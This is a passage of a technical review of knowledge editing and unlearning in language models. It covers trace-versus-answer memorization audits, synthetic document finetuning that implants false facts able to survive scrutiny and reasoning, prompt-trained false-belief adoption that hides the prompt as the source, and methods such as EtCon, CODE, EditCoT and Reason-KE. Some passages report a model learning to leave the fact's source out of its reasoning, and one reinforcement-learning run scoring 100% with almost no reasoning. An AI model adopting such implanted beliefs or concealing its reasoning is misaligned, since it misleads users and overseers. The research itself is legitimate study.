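Even a clear gap between trace and answer can mislead. In *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined how such gaps arise. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the biographies of 60 invented authors, each with its own canary, a distinctive phrase planted in training data so that researchers can check for it later. They also taught the model to repeat the biography in its trace before answering, then applied NPO to the answers alone.

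To test the model, they gave it the first six words of each canary and looked for the whole phrase in the trace and in the answer:

$$\Delta = \text{share of traces with the phrase} - \text{share of answers with the phrase}$$

The phrase appeared in 83% of the traces and 60% of the answers. The unlearning did not target the traces, so the model may just have been reciting text it had learned to put there. The difference therefore doesn't establish that the weights still hold information missing from the answers. In 12 of the 14 cases where only the trace contained the phrase, the answer repeated the six words and stopped, so the model seemed to have learned to cut its answer short.

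The audit then kept the weights fixed and either removed the trace or replaced it with one short sentence, such as "Completing a fact I know about" the author. The table shows the share of answers that contained the phrase for two training runs of the Qwen model and one of a Llama model.

| Model | Gap Δ | Own trace | Short sentence | Empty trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B distill, first run | +23 points | 60% | 37% | 20% |
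| Qwen 7B distill, second run | +18 points | 68% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama 8B distill | −92 points | 100% | 100% | 98% |

The new trace had opposite effects in the two Qwen runs, although their gaps were similar. In the first, the answers lost the phrase more often without the model's own trace, perhaps because the model had been copying from it. In the second, nearly every answer recovered the phrase, so the weights had kept it. The gap alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

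The Llama result is a measurement error. Unlearning had not worked at all, but most outputs lacked the closing think tag, and Li and colleagues treated those outputs as having an empty trace. This gave a gap of −92 points. Treating the whole output as the trace gives +92 points from the same text. The same error could occur with edited reasoning models, since some editing methods also remove the tags.

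The audit covers two small models and invented facts, and its traces were designed to repeat the biographies. Its warning applies most directly to benchmarks like R-TOFU, which also train a model on reasoning traces and then test unlearning methods that don't account for them. It applies less to the WMDP results, where the hazardous knowledge came from ordinary training.

Replacing the trace would also be a good experiment on edited models. Researchers could keep the weights fixed and give the model traces of equal length, one about something neutral, one about the Champ de Mars, and one containing only doubts about the first answer. If only the Champ de Mars trace brought back Paris, neither length nor doubt could be the cause.

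### Why erasing and replacing are different tests

An unlearned model succeeds if it doesn't reveal the forgotten fact, so it can refuse, say that it doesn't know, or give any wrong answer. An edited model has to give one particular answer and reason from it. A reasoning trace that ends in "I don't know" therefore counts as a success for unlearning but not for editing.

Reasoning traces also need to be scored differently after editing than after unlearning. Any statement of the forgotten fact is a leak after unlearning, but an edited model can mention the original fact and still use the edit correctly.

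Most importantly, erasing a fact doesn't add a false one. A model that has forgotten where the Eiffel Tower stands may still recall or infer the answer, but it has no false claim about Rome to reject. Unlearning can therefore provide evidence about leftover knowledge, inference and unfamiliar contexts, but not about whether self-correction overturns an edit. In an edited model, "Rome" may suppress "Paris" more effectively than a gap in knowledge would, or it may trigger the self-correction that brings "Paris" back.

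CiPO comes closer to editing, because it makes a model forget an answer by training it to give a different one. The model generates the new answer and a reasoning trace that leads to it. In each round, CiPO samples fresh responses from the current model and trains it to prefer the replacement text to them. The aim is partly to avoid refusals, which can reveal what a developer wanted the model to forget. But the replacement only has to be coherent and free of the old information, whereas an edited model has to answer "Rome" whether or not the rest of its knowledge supports that answer.

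## Facts implanted by training on many documents, tested under reasoning

A new fact should last longer in a chain of thought if the model's related knowledge changes to support it. Synthetic document finetuning is meant to do this by training the model on thousands of generated documents written as if the new fact were true. Facts implanted this way often survive indirect questions, explicit doubt and longer reasoning, which makes them the main exception to the failures seen with single-fact edits. They are much less likely to survive when they contradict basic knowledge about the world.

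### From one fact to 40,000 documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one at a time. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Describe a world in which the fact is true. The description runs to several paragraphs and includes background, supporting evidence and consequences. One false fact is that traders unconsciously favour prices related by Fibonacci ratios. Its description adds an invented discoverer, brain-imaging studies and a hedge fund that profits from the effect.
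2. Generate documents from the description. A language model lists types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, thinks of specific examples of each, writes them and revises them once. The standard set has 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and costs about $80 to generate.
3. Train on the documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, using LoRA. Every synthetic document begins with a short marker, which the model reads but does not learn to write. Without the marker and the web pages, the model brings up the new fact in answers to barely related questions.

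For a document with tokens d₁ to d_T, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(d) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p(d_i \mid \text{marker}, d_1, \ldots, d_{i-1})$$

ROME fits one answer to one short prompt, while this loss covers every token of 40,000 texts. The model has to predict both the new fact in many contexts and the text that follows it. This should make self-refutation less likely, because the documents support the fact rather than retract it. The description can also specify which related facts change. For example, a description of a world where gravity follows an inverse cube law could state whether a year is still the same length.

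Slocum and colleagues sorted their facts into four groups. The cutoff is the date when the model's training data ends.

| Group | Example of a false fact | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science or history |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Seems plausible but contradicts technical knowledge |
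| Before cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts reports of a recent event |
| After cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |

We can't use the after-cutoff facts to test whether an original fact resurfaces, because the model never learned one. The subtle and before-cutoff facts are the most useful for this question. Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome would probably count as egregious.

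For comparison, Slocum and colleagues also tried prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, they had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) for each fact and kept the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they split the description into single-sentence claims and inserted the claims.

### Tasks several steps away from the fact

Three kinds of test check whether a model uses the new fact when it isn't asked about the fact directly. Downstream tasks have the model do something such as write code for a smart oven. Causal questions ask about a consequence of the fact. Fermi estimates ask for a rough calculation whose result should depend on it. In one example from Slocum and colleagues, the new fact is that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and the model must estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Hotter ovens may wear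 out sooner, so the new fact should affect the estimate.

A second language model judged whether each response fit the new fact or the original one. Document training and prompting both led models to use the new fact in all three kinds of test, although less reliably for egregious facts in the downstream tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed to get models to use the new fact.

The Fermi test can be easier than it sounds. In a printed example, the model trained on the Fibonacci documents estimates the tuition revenue of graduate programs that combine psychology and finance. It mentions the Fibonacci research as a reason for demand, then multiplies 14 programs by 68 students by $64,350. The multiplication would work without the new fact. Document training also makes models mention an implanted fact more often than they otherwise would, even with the marker and the web pages, and this could raise scores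 without better reasoning. The results are good evidence that the new fact comes up in distant contexts, but weaker evidence that the model reasons from it.

### Scrutiny and longer reasoning

In another test, Slocum and colleagues warned the model that it had just been trained on something false and told it to answer from common sense and first principles. This only slightly reduced the use of facts implanted by document training, but greatly reduced the use of facts supplied by a prompt. One implanted fact reverses the result of a 2022 referendum in which Kansas voters rejected an amendment to remove abortion protections from the state constitution. After the warning, the model trained on documents still wrote that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The prompted model and the one edited with AlphaEdit gave the true result.

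The researchers also confronted the models with outside facts that contradicted the implanted ones, much as the Eiffel Tower's location on the Champ de Mars contradicts the claim that it is in Rome. Although their knowledge was still inconsistent, the models trained on documents usually kept the implanted fact and explained the contradiction away, often with vague remarks about nuance.

Longer reasoning made little difference either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, choosing two each from the egregious, subtle and before-cutoff groups. They lengthened its reasoning in four ways:

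- They asked for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps of thinking.
- They asked for increasingly rigorous analysis from first principles.
- They asked the model to think for a simulated period, from five seconds to a working day.
- They forced an exact number of thinking tokens by cutting long traces short and preventing short ones from ending.

The prompts also told the model to question its knowledge and look for contradictions. None of the four approaches consistently reduced its use of the new facts. In one trace about cakes, the model noted that 350°F, the original figure, is common advice, but it still settled on the implanted 450°F.

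Traces switched between the original fact and the new one in at most 10% of cases in either direction. These switches were usually to the original fact for egregious edits and to the new fact for more plausible ones. This is hard to reconcile with a large, constant risk of reverting each time the model uses the fact. For these facts, the model mostly keeps the version it adopts early in its trace. Encouraging the model to correct itself also wasn't enough to bring back the original fact.

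However, the traces were at most 1,200 tokens long, because longer ones only repeated earlier statements. This is close to the 1,024-token limit in Ren and colleagues' tests of weight editing, but reasoning models can write far longer traces on hard problems. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training doesn't reward models for questioning facts they have learned, and that future training might.

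The scoring may also hide some failures. It excluded responses that the judge labeled ambiguous, and the judge was told to use that label when a response substantially supported both versions of the fact. A response that stated the new fact and then wavered could therefore have been left out of the results. The low rate of switching within traces makes this less worrying, but doesn't rule it out.

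Studies of weight editing haven't tested the same edited model with thinking on and off. Slocum and colleagues also came close to this comparison, using Qwen3 models of several sizes. With thinking off, Qwen3 did about 20% worse than Llama on two tests that show the model both versions of the fact. They mention no such drop with thinking on, so thinking doesn't seem to have hurt the implanted facts on average. An average can't show how many individual facts thinking overturned or rescued.

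### Where implanted facts fail

A model trained on documents about the inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems. But when asked to find what was false in a text that stated this law, the model correctly rejected it.

A harder test gives the model full descriptions of both the true and false worlds and asks it to reason about which is correct. Neither document training nor prompting did well with egregious facts. Results were better for more plausible facts, even though this test shows the model far more of the original version than the multiple-choice probe used to measure self-refutation.

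Slocum and colleagues could partly predict these differences before training. They gave the original model two-choice questions and measured the log probability of the false option. Across the 24 facts, that log probability explained about 60% of the variation in most of their measures of success. The model's own ratings of each fact's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted success less well. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly suggests that whether a belief holds across contexts probably depends more on its content than on how the model acquired it.

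A model can stop using even a plausible implanted fact if it finds evidence against it. When a simulated web search returned the true description, models used the implanted fact substantially less. Such a search could also make the unedited model accept a false description, so the models were deferring to search results in general. A reasoning model that checks its claims online could easily recover the original fact, even if its own reasoning would not lead it to reject the implanted one.

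### False facts supplied in the prompt

Document training requires a separate run for each new fact or set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would treat any fact in a special part of its prompt as its own knowledge. They trained Qwen3 8B on documents about roughly 1,000 facts, placing each document's fact f before it:

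$$\mathcal{L}(d, f) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p(d_i \mid f, d_1, \ldots, d_{i-1})$$

They then tested it with thinking on, using 25 false facts that were not in its training. A response counted as a success only if it followed the false fact and neither the trace nor the answer named the prompt as the fact's source.

The untrained model scored near zero. It sometimes reasoned from the false fact, but almost always attributed it to the prompt when it did. On causal questions and Fermi estimates, the trained model came close to models trained on documents for each individual fact. The exception was facts about events after its training cutoff, which it often attributed to the prompt, apparently because it knew nothing about those events.

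Sutradhar and Roger also tested 50 claims from two public datasets. Some were counterfactual edits like those in editing benchmarks, such as making the actor Akshay Kumar a haiku poet. The trained model succeeded on about 55% of the questions about these claims, compared with about 78% for facts from their own generator.

Some of the questions are weak tests of whether the model has adopted a fact. One prompt states that Mark Zuckerberg invented Python in 2015, then asks how many years passed between Facebook's founding and Python's invention, "based on this account". In its trace, the model refers to "the given account", checks the wording of the question and answers 11 years. The judge counted this as a success, but a model that knew the claim was false could give the same answer.

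The trained model also resisted objections better. In one test, the user asked whether a false fact was accurate and then objected twice. The untrained model supported the fact throughout in 0.6% of conversations, and the trained model did so in 47%. The denominator for the first figure includes conversations in which the model rejected the fact immediately. Models trained on documents about the individual fact resisted objections even better.

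Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward responses that followed the fact without naming the prompt as its source. With this training, the share of conversations that withstood both objections rose to 55%. But the reward also applied to the reasoning trace, so the model may partly have learned to leave the source out of its reasoning. In one unsuccessful run, the model scored 100% while writing almost no reasoning.

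To check whether the model still represented the fact as false without saying so, the researchers used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal vectors into words it is likely to produce. After a false fact in the prompt, the lens's top ten words included an average of 0.53 words about falsity in the untrained model and 0.01 in the trained one. This suggests that the trained model no longer represents the fact as false. However, the readings were also lower for false statements placed elsewhere in the system prompt. Before reinforcement learning, the readings also did not predict which facts would withstand objections.

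This approach may work less well on larger models. After similar training, Qwen3.6 27B followed about 90% of the facts, but at most 20% of the time did it follow them without naming the prompt. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments with ordinary document training, by contrast, larger models used the new facts at least as often as smaller ones.

### Why documents work better than single-fact edits

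The advantage of document training could come from the number of documents, the range of contexts and consequences they cover, or the plausibility of the facts. Slocum and colleagues ran several comparisons that help separate these explanations.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Editing method | Model and facts | Document training did much better than AlphaEdit |
| Number of different documents | Number of training steps | Little effect on plausible facts, but fewer documents hurt egregious ones |
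| Variety of documents | Total of 40,000 documents | Little effect on direct questions, but more variety greatly improved indirect use |
| Fact | Training procedure | More plausible facts usually did better |
| Number of rewordings per claim | AlphaEdit and the facts | No consistent improvement |

Plausibility can't explain the gap between document training and AlphaEdit, because both were used to implant the same facts. It may explain part of the contrast with other studies of weight editing, which often use absurd edits.

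Models generally learned the new facts with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, but those runs also differed in the amount of training. When the number of training steps was fixed, repeating a smaller set of documents worked well for plausible facts. For one egregious fact, the model used it in 80% of open-ended answers after training on 40,000 different documents, but in only 50% after training on 2,000.

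The variety comparison is the strongest evidence for coverage. When all 40,000 texts were paraphrases of the same description, the model could still answer direct questions with the new fact, but it needed more varied documents to use that fact in distant tasks. This fits the earlier finding that CaKE's exercises improved multi-hop accuracy much more than training on plain statements of a fact. However, the paraphrases included background and consequences, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen with 40,000 restatements of a bare fact. It also doesn't separate the variety of contexts from the variety of consequences. The tests with longer traces used only the standard documents.

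The size of the weight change seems less important. A LoRA update restricted to rank one, the same rank as a ROME edit, implanted facts well after ten passes through the documents, though LoRA normally changes many matrices and ROME changes one. The apparent credibility of the documents also mattered little. Replacing invented experts and institutions with famous ones made no difference, and labelling every document as false weakened only the egregious facts. Document training therefore doesn't seem to work mainly by providing convincing evidence, though that could explain why news articles in the prompt reduce self-refutation.

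Implanted facts may resist scrutiny partly because training on documents makes models less sceptical in general. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether rivers, companies and other things were real or fictional. For the ones they had invented, the probability of "real" rose from under 1% in the original Qwen3 8B to 34% on average in models trained on documents about one false fact. The same models remained confident that real things were real. If document training makes a model less ready to reject false claims in general, an implanted fact could survive reasoning without being well connected to the rest of the model's knowledge.

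The comparison with AlphaEdit is also somewhat unfair to weight editing. AlphaEdit needs a short subject and object, and "the amendment passed by a surprisingly narrow margin" fits that format badly. A fairer test would insert the simple facts in MQuAKE with both AlphaEdit and document training, then count how often the original facts return in long traces. It would also include a condition where the training documents don't explain why the fact is true, since most editing methods receive only a bare triple.

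## Editing methods that act on the reasoning as well as the fact

Training on synthetic documents changes what a model writes after it states a new fact, but the standard recipe takes 40,000 documents per fact. Several newer methods act directly on the chain of thought. Some train the edited model on its own reasoning, so that it learns both the new fact and a tendency to keep to it. Others store the new fact outside the model and make the model use it in its reasoning. Both can raise accuracy considerably, although most tests score only the final answer.

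### EtCon: an edit followed by reinforcement learning

In *EtCon*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that edits fail in free generation because the editing method fits the new answer to a correct preceding text, but the model later has to continue from text it wrote itself. Their method therefore first edits the model and then trains it on its own complete outputs.

In the first stage, the model writes its own training text. A prompt gives it the question and the new answer and asks for step-by-step reasoning that leads to that answer. Chains that clearly end somewhere else are discarded and generated again. The rest go between think tags, with the new answer after them. Training then changes one MLP matrix in each of five layers (7 to 11 in Llama 3 8B), using the loss

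$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(r_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\big)\big], \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here r_t is the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability before this edit. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.6, the loss stops raising a token's probability once it reaches 1.6 times its pre-edit value.

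This limit protects the rest of the model, but it makes the edit very weak. If the new answer starts with a probability of 0.001, training stops raising it at about 0.0016, unless a training step overshoots. After 1,000 CounterFact edits with this stage alone, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer only 3.3% of the time, up from 0.6% before editing.

The second stage uses GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes eight complete responses to each question, and each response i gets a reward R_i. Its advantage is the difference from the group's average:

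$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} R_j$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and it penalizes the model for moving too far from the one produced by the first stage. The reward is a weighted sum of four terms, each 0 or 1.

| Term | Weight | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | The final answer matches the new answer exactly |
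| Cleanliness | 0.15 | The output contains nothing extraneous |
| Consistency | 0.10 | The reasoning is coherent and agrees with the final answer |
| Format | 0.05 | The output has the required structure |

With both stages, the success rate on CounterFact rose from 3.3% to 67.1%.

Li and colleagues also added the second stage, reinforcement learning, to other editing methods. The next table shows results on ZsRE with Llama 3 8B before and after this stage. The model reasoned step by step and wrote its answers freely, and GPT-4.1 judged them.

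| Starting model | Edited question | Paraphrase | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.8% → 5.2% | 2.4% → 4.7% | 38.6% → 38.4% |
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 16.6% → 62.9% | 15.5% → 52.7% | 29.3% → 24.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 18.7% → 50.4% | 14.0% → 38.7% | 6.3% → 5.4% |

The complete EtCon method reached 73.5% on the edited questions and 63.1% on paraphrases. However, its second stage, reinforcement learning, could not repair a model that editing had already severely damaged. On Qwen2.5 7B, 1,000 AlphaEdit edits from QAEdit reduced every editing score to zero, and the scores remained at zero after reinforcement learning.

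The model's ability to reason from an edited fact improved much less. On MQuAKE, EtCon's model gave the new fact 54.1% of the time when asked directly, but it correctly answered only 24.2% of two-step questions, 14.6% of three-step questions and 33.3% of four-step questions. AlphaEdit scored 13.9%, 11.3% and 9.5% on the same multi-step questions. EtCon's reinforcement learning used only questions about single facts, which probably explains part of the shortfall.

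EtCon is also one of the few methods in this group with a result on a reasoning model. After 1,000 ZsRE edits with EtCon, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave the new answer to 88.6% of the edited questions. In Ren and colleagues' tests, no weight editor exceeded 46% on the Llama version of this model after only 100 edits, though the two sets of tests used different base models, judges and length limits.

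Success on paraphrases was only 53.5%. That gap of 35 points, compared with 10 on Llama 3 8B, suggests that the reasoning model learned a response to particular wordings. Accuracy on unrelated questions was 17.0%, but without a score for the unedited model we can't tell how much the edit lowered it. No one counted how often the original fact appeared in the traces.

### Why reinforcement learning barely helped the unedited model

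The unedited model gained only 2.4 points, and Li and colleagues conclude that consolidation needs an earlier edit to build on. A simpler possible explanation is that GRPO can only reinforce an answer that the model happens to write. If all eight responses miss the new answer, the accuracy term is zero for all of them and contributes nothing to the advantage. Training can then improve only the format, cleanliness and consistency of the wrong answers.

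If the model gives the new answer with probability p, the chance that at least one of eight independent responses contains it is

$$1 - (1-p)^8$$

The chance of at least one success in eight responses is about 81% for p = 0.19, 8% for p = 0.01 and less than 0.1% for p = 0.0001. Training also repeats questions. If the batch size of 256 counts questions, 100 steps would visit each of the 1,000 questions about 25 times and draw around 200 responses to it. At least one success would then be likely at p = 0.01 but unlikely at p = 0.0001.

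So the edit may only need to make the new answer common enough to be found. This is still unclear, because the study gives no sampling rates for the unedited model. That model's 2.8% could come from questions whose new answer it already knew, and the probability of the new answer could be close to zero on all the others.

EtCon's first stage fits the simpler explanation fairly well. After it, the model's success rate on CounterFact was only 3.3%, hardly above the unedited model's 2.8% on ZsRE, yet reinforcement learning then raised it to 67.1%. The first stage could have made this gain possible by slightly raising the probability of the new answer across hundreds of questions, without a visible change in the success rate. But it also trained the model on chains that lead to the new answer, which may also have mattered.

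To help decide this, researchers could draw a thousand responses per question from each starting model and count the new answers. They could also insert a few successful responses into the unedited model's groups. If that model then learned as well as the edited models, a prior edit would be just one way to obtain the first successes.

The other gains may also come from reinforcement learning teaching the facts themselves, since it rewards the model for giving one exact answer to the edited question. AlphaEdit's rise from 18.7% to 50.4% therefore doesn't show that the weights already held the missing facts and that the model had only failed to express them.

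### CODE: learning from a copy that has read the story

Li and colleagues, who devised the self-refutation rate, also developed CODE. They had found that a model seldom contradicts a new fact when its prompt contains a news article explaining the change. CODE uses the model with this prompt as a teacher for a copy that isn't given the article.

Let q be a question about the edited fact and N the article. The teacher is the unedited model with frozen weights and the article in its prompt, and the student starts from the same weights and gets only the question:

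$$\pi_T(\cdot \mid q) = \pi_{\text{pre}}(\cdot \mid q, N), \qquad \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)$$

In the first stage, the teacher writes several chains of thought. Each chain z gets a score for how probable it makes the new answer o′ when the unedited model reads the chain without the article:

$$\text{score}(z) = \frac{1}{|o'|}\sum_{j} \log \pi_{\text{pre}}(o'_j \mid q, z, o'_{<j})$$

This favours chains that carry enough of the explanation to make the new answer follow. The student trains on the best one with LoRA.

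In the second stage, the student writes its own responses y. At every token, the loss compares the student's predictions with those of the teacher, which receives the same partial response plus the article:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\left[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of predictions match. It is large when the teacher assigns a high probability to a token and the student assigns it a low one.

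Suppose the student writes that ABBA performed *The Unforgettable Fire* and then begins to retract it. The teacher has been given information about the rediscovered tapes and will usually predict a different continuation, so the loss corrects the student where the retraction begins. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's chains would never show the student its own half-finished retraction. The loss also gives a target for every token, so unlike GRPO, it doesn't depend on the student happening to write the new answer.

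The table shows results for edits from MQuAKE's two-step questions, including versions of CODE with one part removed. CaKE trains on multi-hop exercises, so one row shows CODE with comparable extra data. "Steps" is hop-wise accuracy and "refuted" is the self-refutation rate.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: steps | Llama: multi-hop | Llama: refuted | Qwen2.5 7B: steps | Qwen: multi-hop | Qwen: refuted |
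|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 20.3% | 1.5% | – | 19.8% | 1.5% | – |
| EMMET | 48.2% | 18.5% | 22.9% | 44.4% | 34.0% | 25.9% |
| CODE | 85.2% | 67.0% | 6.5% | 89.2% | 75.3% | 5.8% |
| CODE without articles | 36.9% | 14.8% | 22.7% | 71.0% | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| CODE without first stage | 10.9% | 12.0% | 0.9% | 26.1% | 31.0% | 45.4% |
| CODE without second stage | 20.7% | 5.0% | 21.3% | 27.9% | 11.0% | 11.1% |
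| CaKE | 65.6% | 69.3% | 14.3% | 84.4% | 87.8% | 28.6% |
| CODE with extra data | 84.3% | 79.3% | 3.2% | 89.8% | 77.3% | 2.2% |

CODE far outperformed the single-fact editors on all three measures. CaKE scored about 10 points higher than CODE on the multi-hop questions with Qwen, but about 10 points lower with Llama. After 90 simultaneous edits reflecting real-world changes, Qwen's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 72.0% to 39.4% with CaKE but only to 71.7% with CODE.

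The first stage alone raised Llama's hop-wise accuracy only from 20.3% to 20.7%, but without it, the second stage made the model worse. EtCon shows a similar pattern. In both methods, an initial edit with little visible effect seems to bring the model close enough to the desired behaviour for training on its own outputs to work.

The version with the lowest self-refutation rate, 0.9%, is also the worst at giving the new fact, so it has few chances to refute it. The rate is also unstable because it is calculated only over the few edits for which the model gave the new fact. Removing the same stage on Qwen gave a self-refutation rate of 45.4%.

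Li and colleagues also checked whether the models learned the reason for each change. When they added "Why?" to the question, models edited with CODE gave the article's explanation for 66% to 87% of the successful counterfactual edits and for more than 91% of the real-world ones. After the cricket edit, for example, the model cited colonial documents from the 1790s that describe the game in Australia.

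Those documents don't exist, so a counterfactual edit with CODE implants an invented history along with the new fact. This matters less for real updates, where a genuine news report can replace the invented article. But CODE's advantage was also smaller on real updates. On two-step questions from MQuAKE-T, it scored 85.3% with Llama, compared with 84.0% for AdaLoRA. On three-step questions, AdaLoRA led by 79.5% to 70.5%. CODE still had a much lower self-refutation rate, at 0.5% compared with 16% to 17% for AdaLoRA.

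*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) takes a related approach. It uses stories to give each new fact a context, along with multi-step reasoning about the stories. Such stories may improve accuracy as well as consistency, since removing the articles in CODE lowered Llama's multi-hop accuracy by 52 points.

### EditCoT and DecKER: changing the chain instead of the model

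Another way to protect a new fact is to correct the chain of thought after the model has written it. EditCoT, the method in *Knowledge Editing through Chain-of-Thought* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2024), works this way. In one example, the edit changes the origin of bossa nova from Brazil to the German Empire, and the model must name the continent where Sérgio Mendes's type of music originated.

1. The unedited model answers "South America" and writes a chain to justify it. Mendes plays bossa nova, bossa nova comes from Brazil, and Brazil is in South America.
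2. A retriever uses each step to search the stored edits and finds the one about bossa nova. The model classifies this edit as contradicting the chain, supporting it or irrelevant.
3. If there is a contradiction, a second model, the editor, rewrites the whole chain. Bossa nova now comes from the German Empire, which is in Europe.
4. The search starts again with the new chain and continues until it finds no conflict or reaches a limit.
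5. The unedited model reads the final chain and answers "Europe".

In EditCoT, the original fact appears in the first draft by design, and the method succeeds if the editor removes it. This makes resurfacing a problem of detecting the original fact in the draft. The model that holds the original fact doesn't have to write the corrected chain, so the method also avoids having to override that fact within a single response.

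The editor's training data come from the model's own errors. The model first generates a good reasoning chain for a question from HotpotQA, a multi-hop benchmark, using Wikipedia passages. It is then given the first few steps of that chain and continues from memory. If its next step and final answer both contradict the good chain, the two chains become a training example, with the good chain's version of that step as the new fact. From 14,810 questions, this produced only 459 examples for Llama 3 8B and 316 for Qwen2.5 14B. The editor trains once on 80% of these examples and needs no retraining for later edits.

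On 3,000 MQuAKE questions, EditCoT scored 35.4% with Llama and 34.2% with Qwen, compared with 4.0% and 0.0% for ROME. RAE, which searches an edited knowledge graph, scored 54.1% and 26.9%. It can use facts from outside the model, so it depends less on the model's own knowledge of the unedited steps. On a sample of 300 questions, EditCoT's accuracy with Llama fell from 40.3% to 29.7% when the original model rewrote the chain with no special training. Detecting a conflict is evidently easier for a model than writing a chain that uses the new fact.

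Two published examples show how the approach can fail. In the first, the editor correctly reassigned the baseball manager John Farrell to the football club FC Groningen. The retriever then found an unrelated edit about another club, the model mistook it for a conflict, and the editor replaced the correct answer, association football, with baseball. Wang and colleagues estimate that this happens once or twice in 200 cases. More often, the first draft omits the step that the edit concerns. In the second example, the model was asked where a club's sport originated but wrote about where the club was based, so the search found nothing to correct.

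In a later study, *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing*, the same group (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that new facts also disrupt a model's plan for answering. They gave 300 MQuAKE questions to Llama 3.1 8B before and after editing and extracted the sequence of relations from each reasoning chain, such as author, then spouse, then occupation. An edit should leave this sequence unchanged, but none of the four methods tested, including MEMIT and EditCoT, scored above 0.65 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. Random variation between responses could account for some of the difference.

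DecKER has the model write a plan with numbered blanks in place of the entities, plus a hint about the type of each one. It then fills the blanks in order, using a stored edit if one applies and the model's own answer otherwise. Because the plan contains no entities, the original fact can return only if the search of stored edits misses the relevant one. The plan is the same before and after editing by design, so its perfect similarity score isn't independent evidence that the method works. DecKER's accuracy fell only slightly after editing, which is better evidence.

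### Reason-KE: learning to select and apply supplied facts

EditCoT needs several rounds to correct a chain. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA*, instead train a model to write a suitable chain in one pass. Their method, Reason-KE, puts the new facts in the prompt, possibly with irrelevant ones among them, and the model reasons through four stages:

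1. It acknowledges the updated information.
2. It determines whether each fact is relevant to the question.
3. It applies the relevant facts and ignores the others.
4. It reasons from those facts to the answer.

DeepSeek-R1 generated 9,218 example chains in this format, one for each question in MQuAKE-CF, with the correct answer included in its prompt. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on these chains. The fine-tuned model answered an average of 90.2% of the test questions correctly across three levels of distraction, compared with 72.6% for RAE and 43.1% for EditCoT.

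Removing parts of the training chains shows what the reasoning contributes. The table shows accuracy for increasing numbers of irrelevant facts in the prompt.

| Training text | No irrelevant facts | Some | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four stages | 93.8% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| Without "apply or ignore" | 87.8% | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Answer only | 92.0% | 50.6% | 38.4% |

When the prompt contained only relevant facts, a model trained to answer without reasoning did almost as well as one that wrote all four stages. When the prompt contained the largest number of irrelevant facts, it scored 49 points lower than the model that wrote all four stages. Written reasoning helped mainly by letting the model choose the right facts.

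High scores in the first column are easier to reach on this benchmark than they look. In 1,852 of the 3,000 test questions, the final answer is the new object of one of the edits, so a model can copy it. The test questions may also be too similar to the training questions. Wu and colleagues state that the two sets share no items, which is hard to reconcile with the usual description of the 3,000 questions as a subset of the 9,218. Even if no items overlap, both sets use the same small group of relations.

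DUNE, a benchmark of edits written in ordinary language, is a more independent test. When there were no irrelevant facts, Reason-KE outscored EditCoT on DUNE by only 5 points on arithmetic, 3 on new information and 1 on scientific reasoning.

### Right answers from unfaithful chains

A model trained on such examples can learn the format without learning to use the new fact. *Reason-KE++*, a follow-up by the same group, gives the example of a model that goes from NASA to Houston even though an edit in the prompt contradicts that step. The original fact returns in the middle of an otherwise orderly chain, as it does after weight editing.

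*Reason-KE++* reports that rewarding only the right final answer made the reasoning chains worse. Final accuracy rose, but hop accuracy collapsed to 19.00%. The method's own hop score checks only whether the chain has the right number of sub-questions. If the 19% measures the same thing, it shows that the model skipped or merged steps, not that it stated false facts in them.

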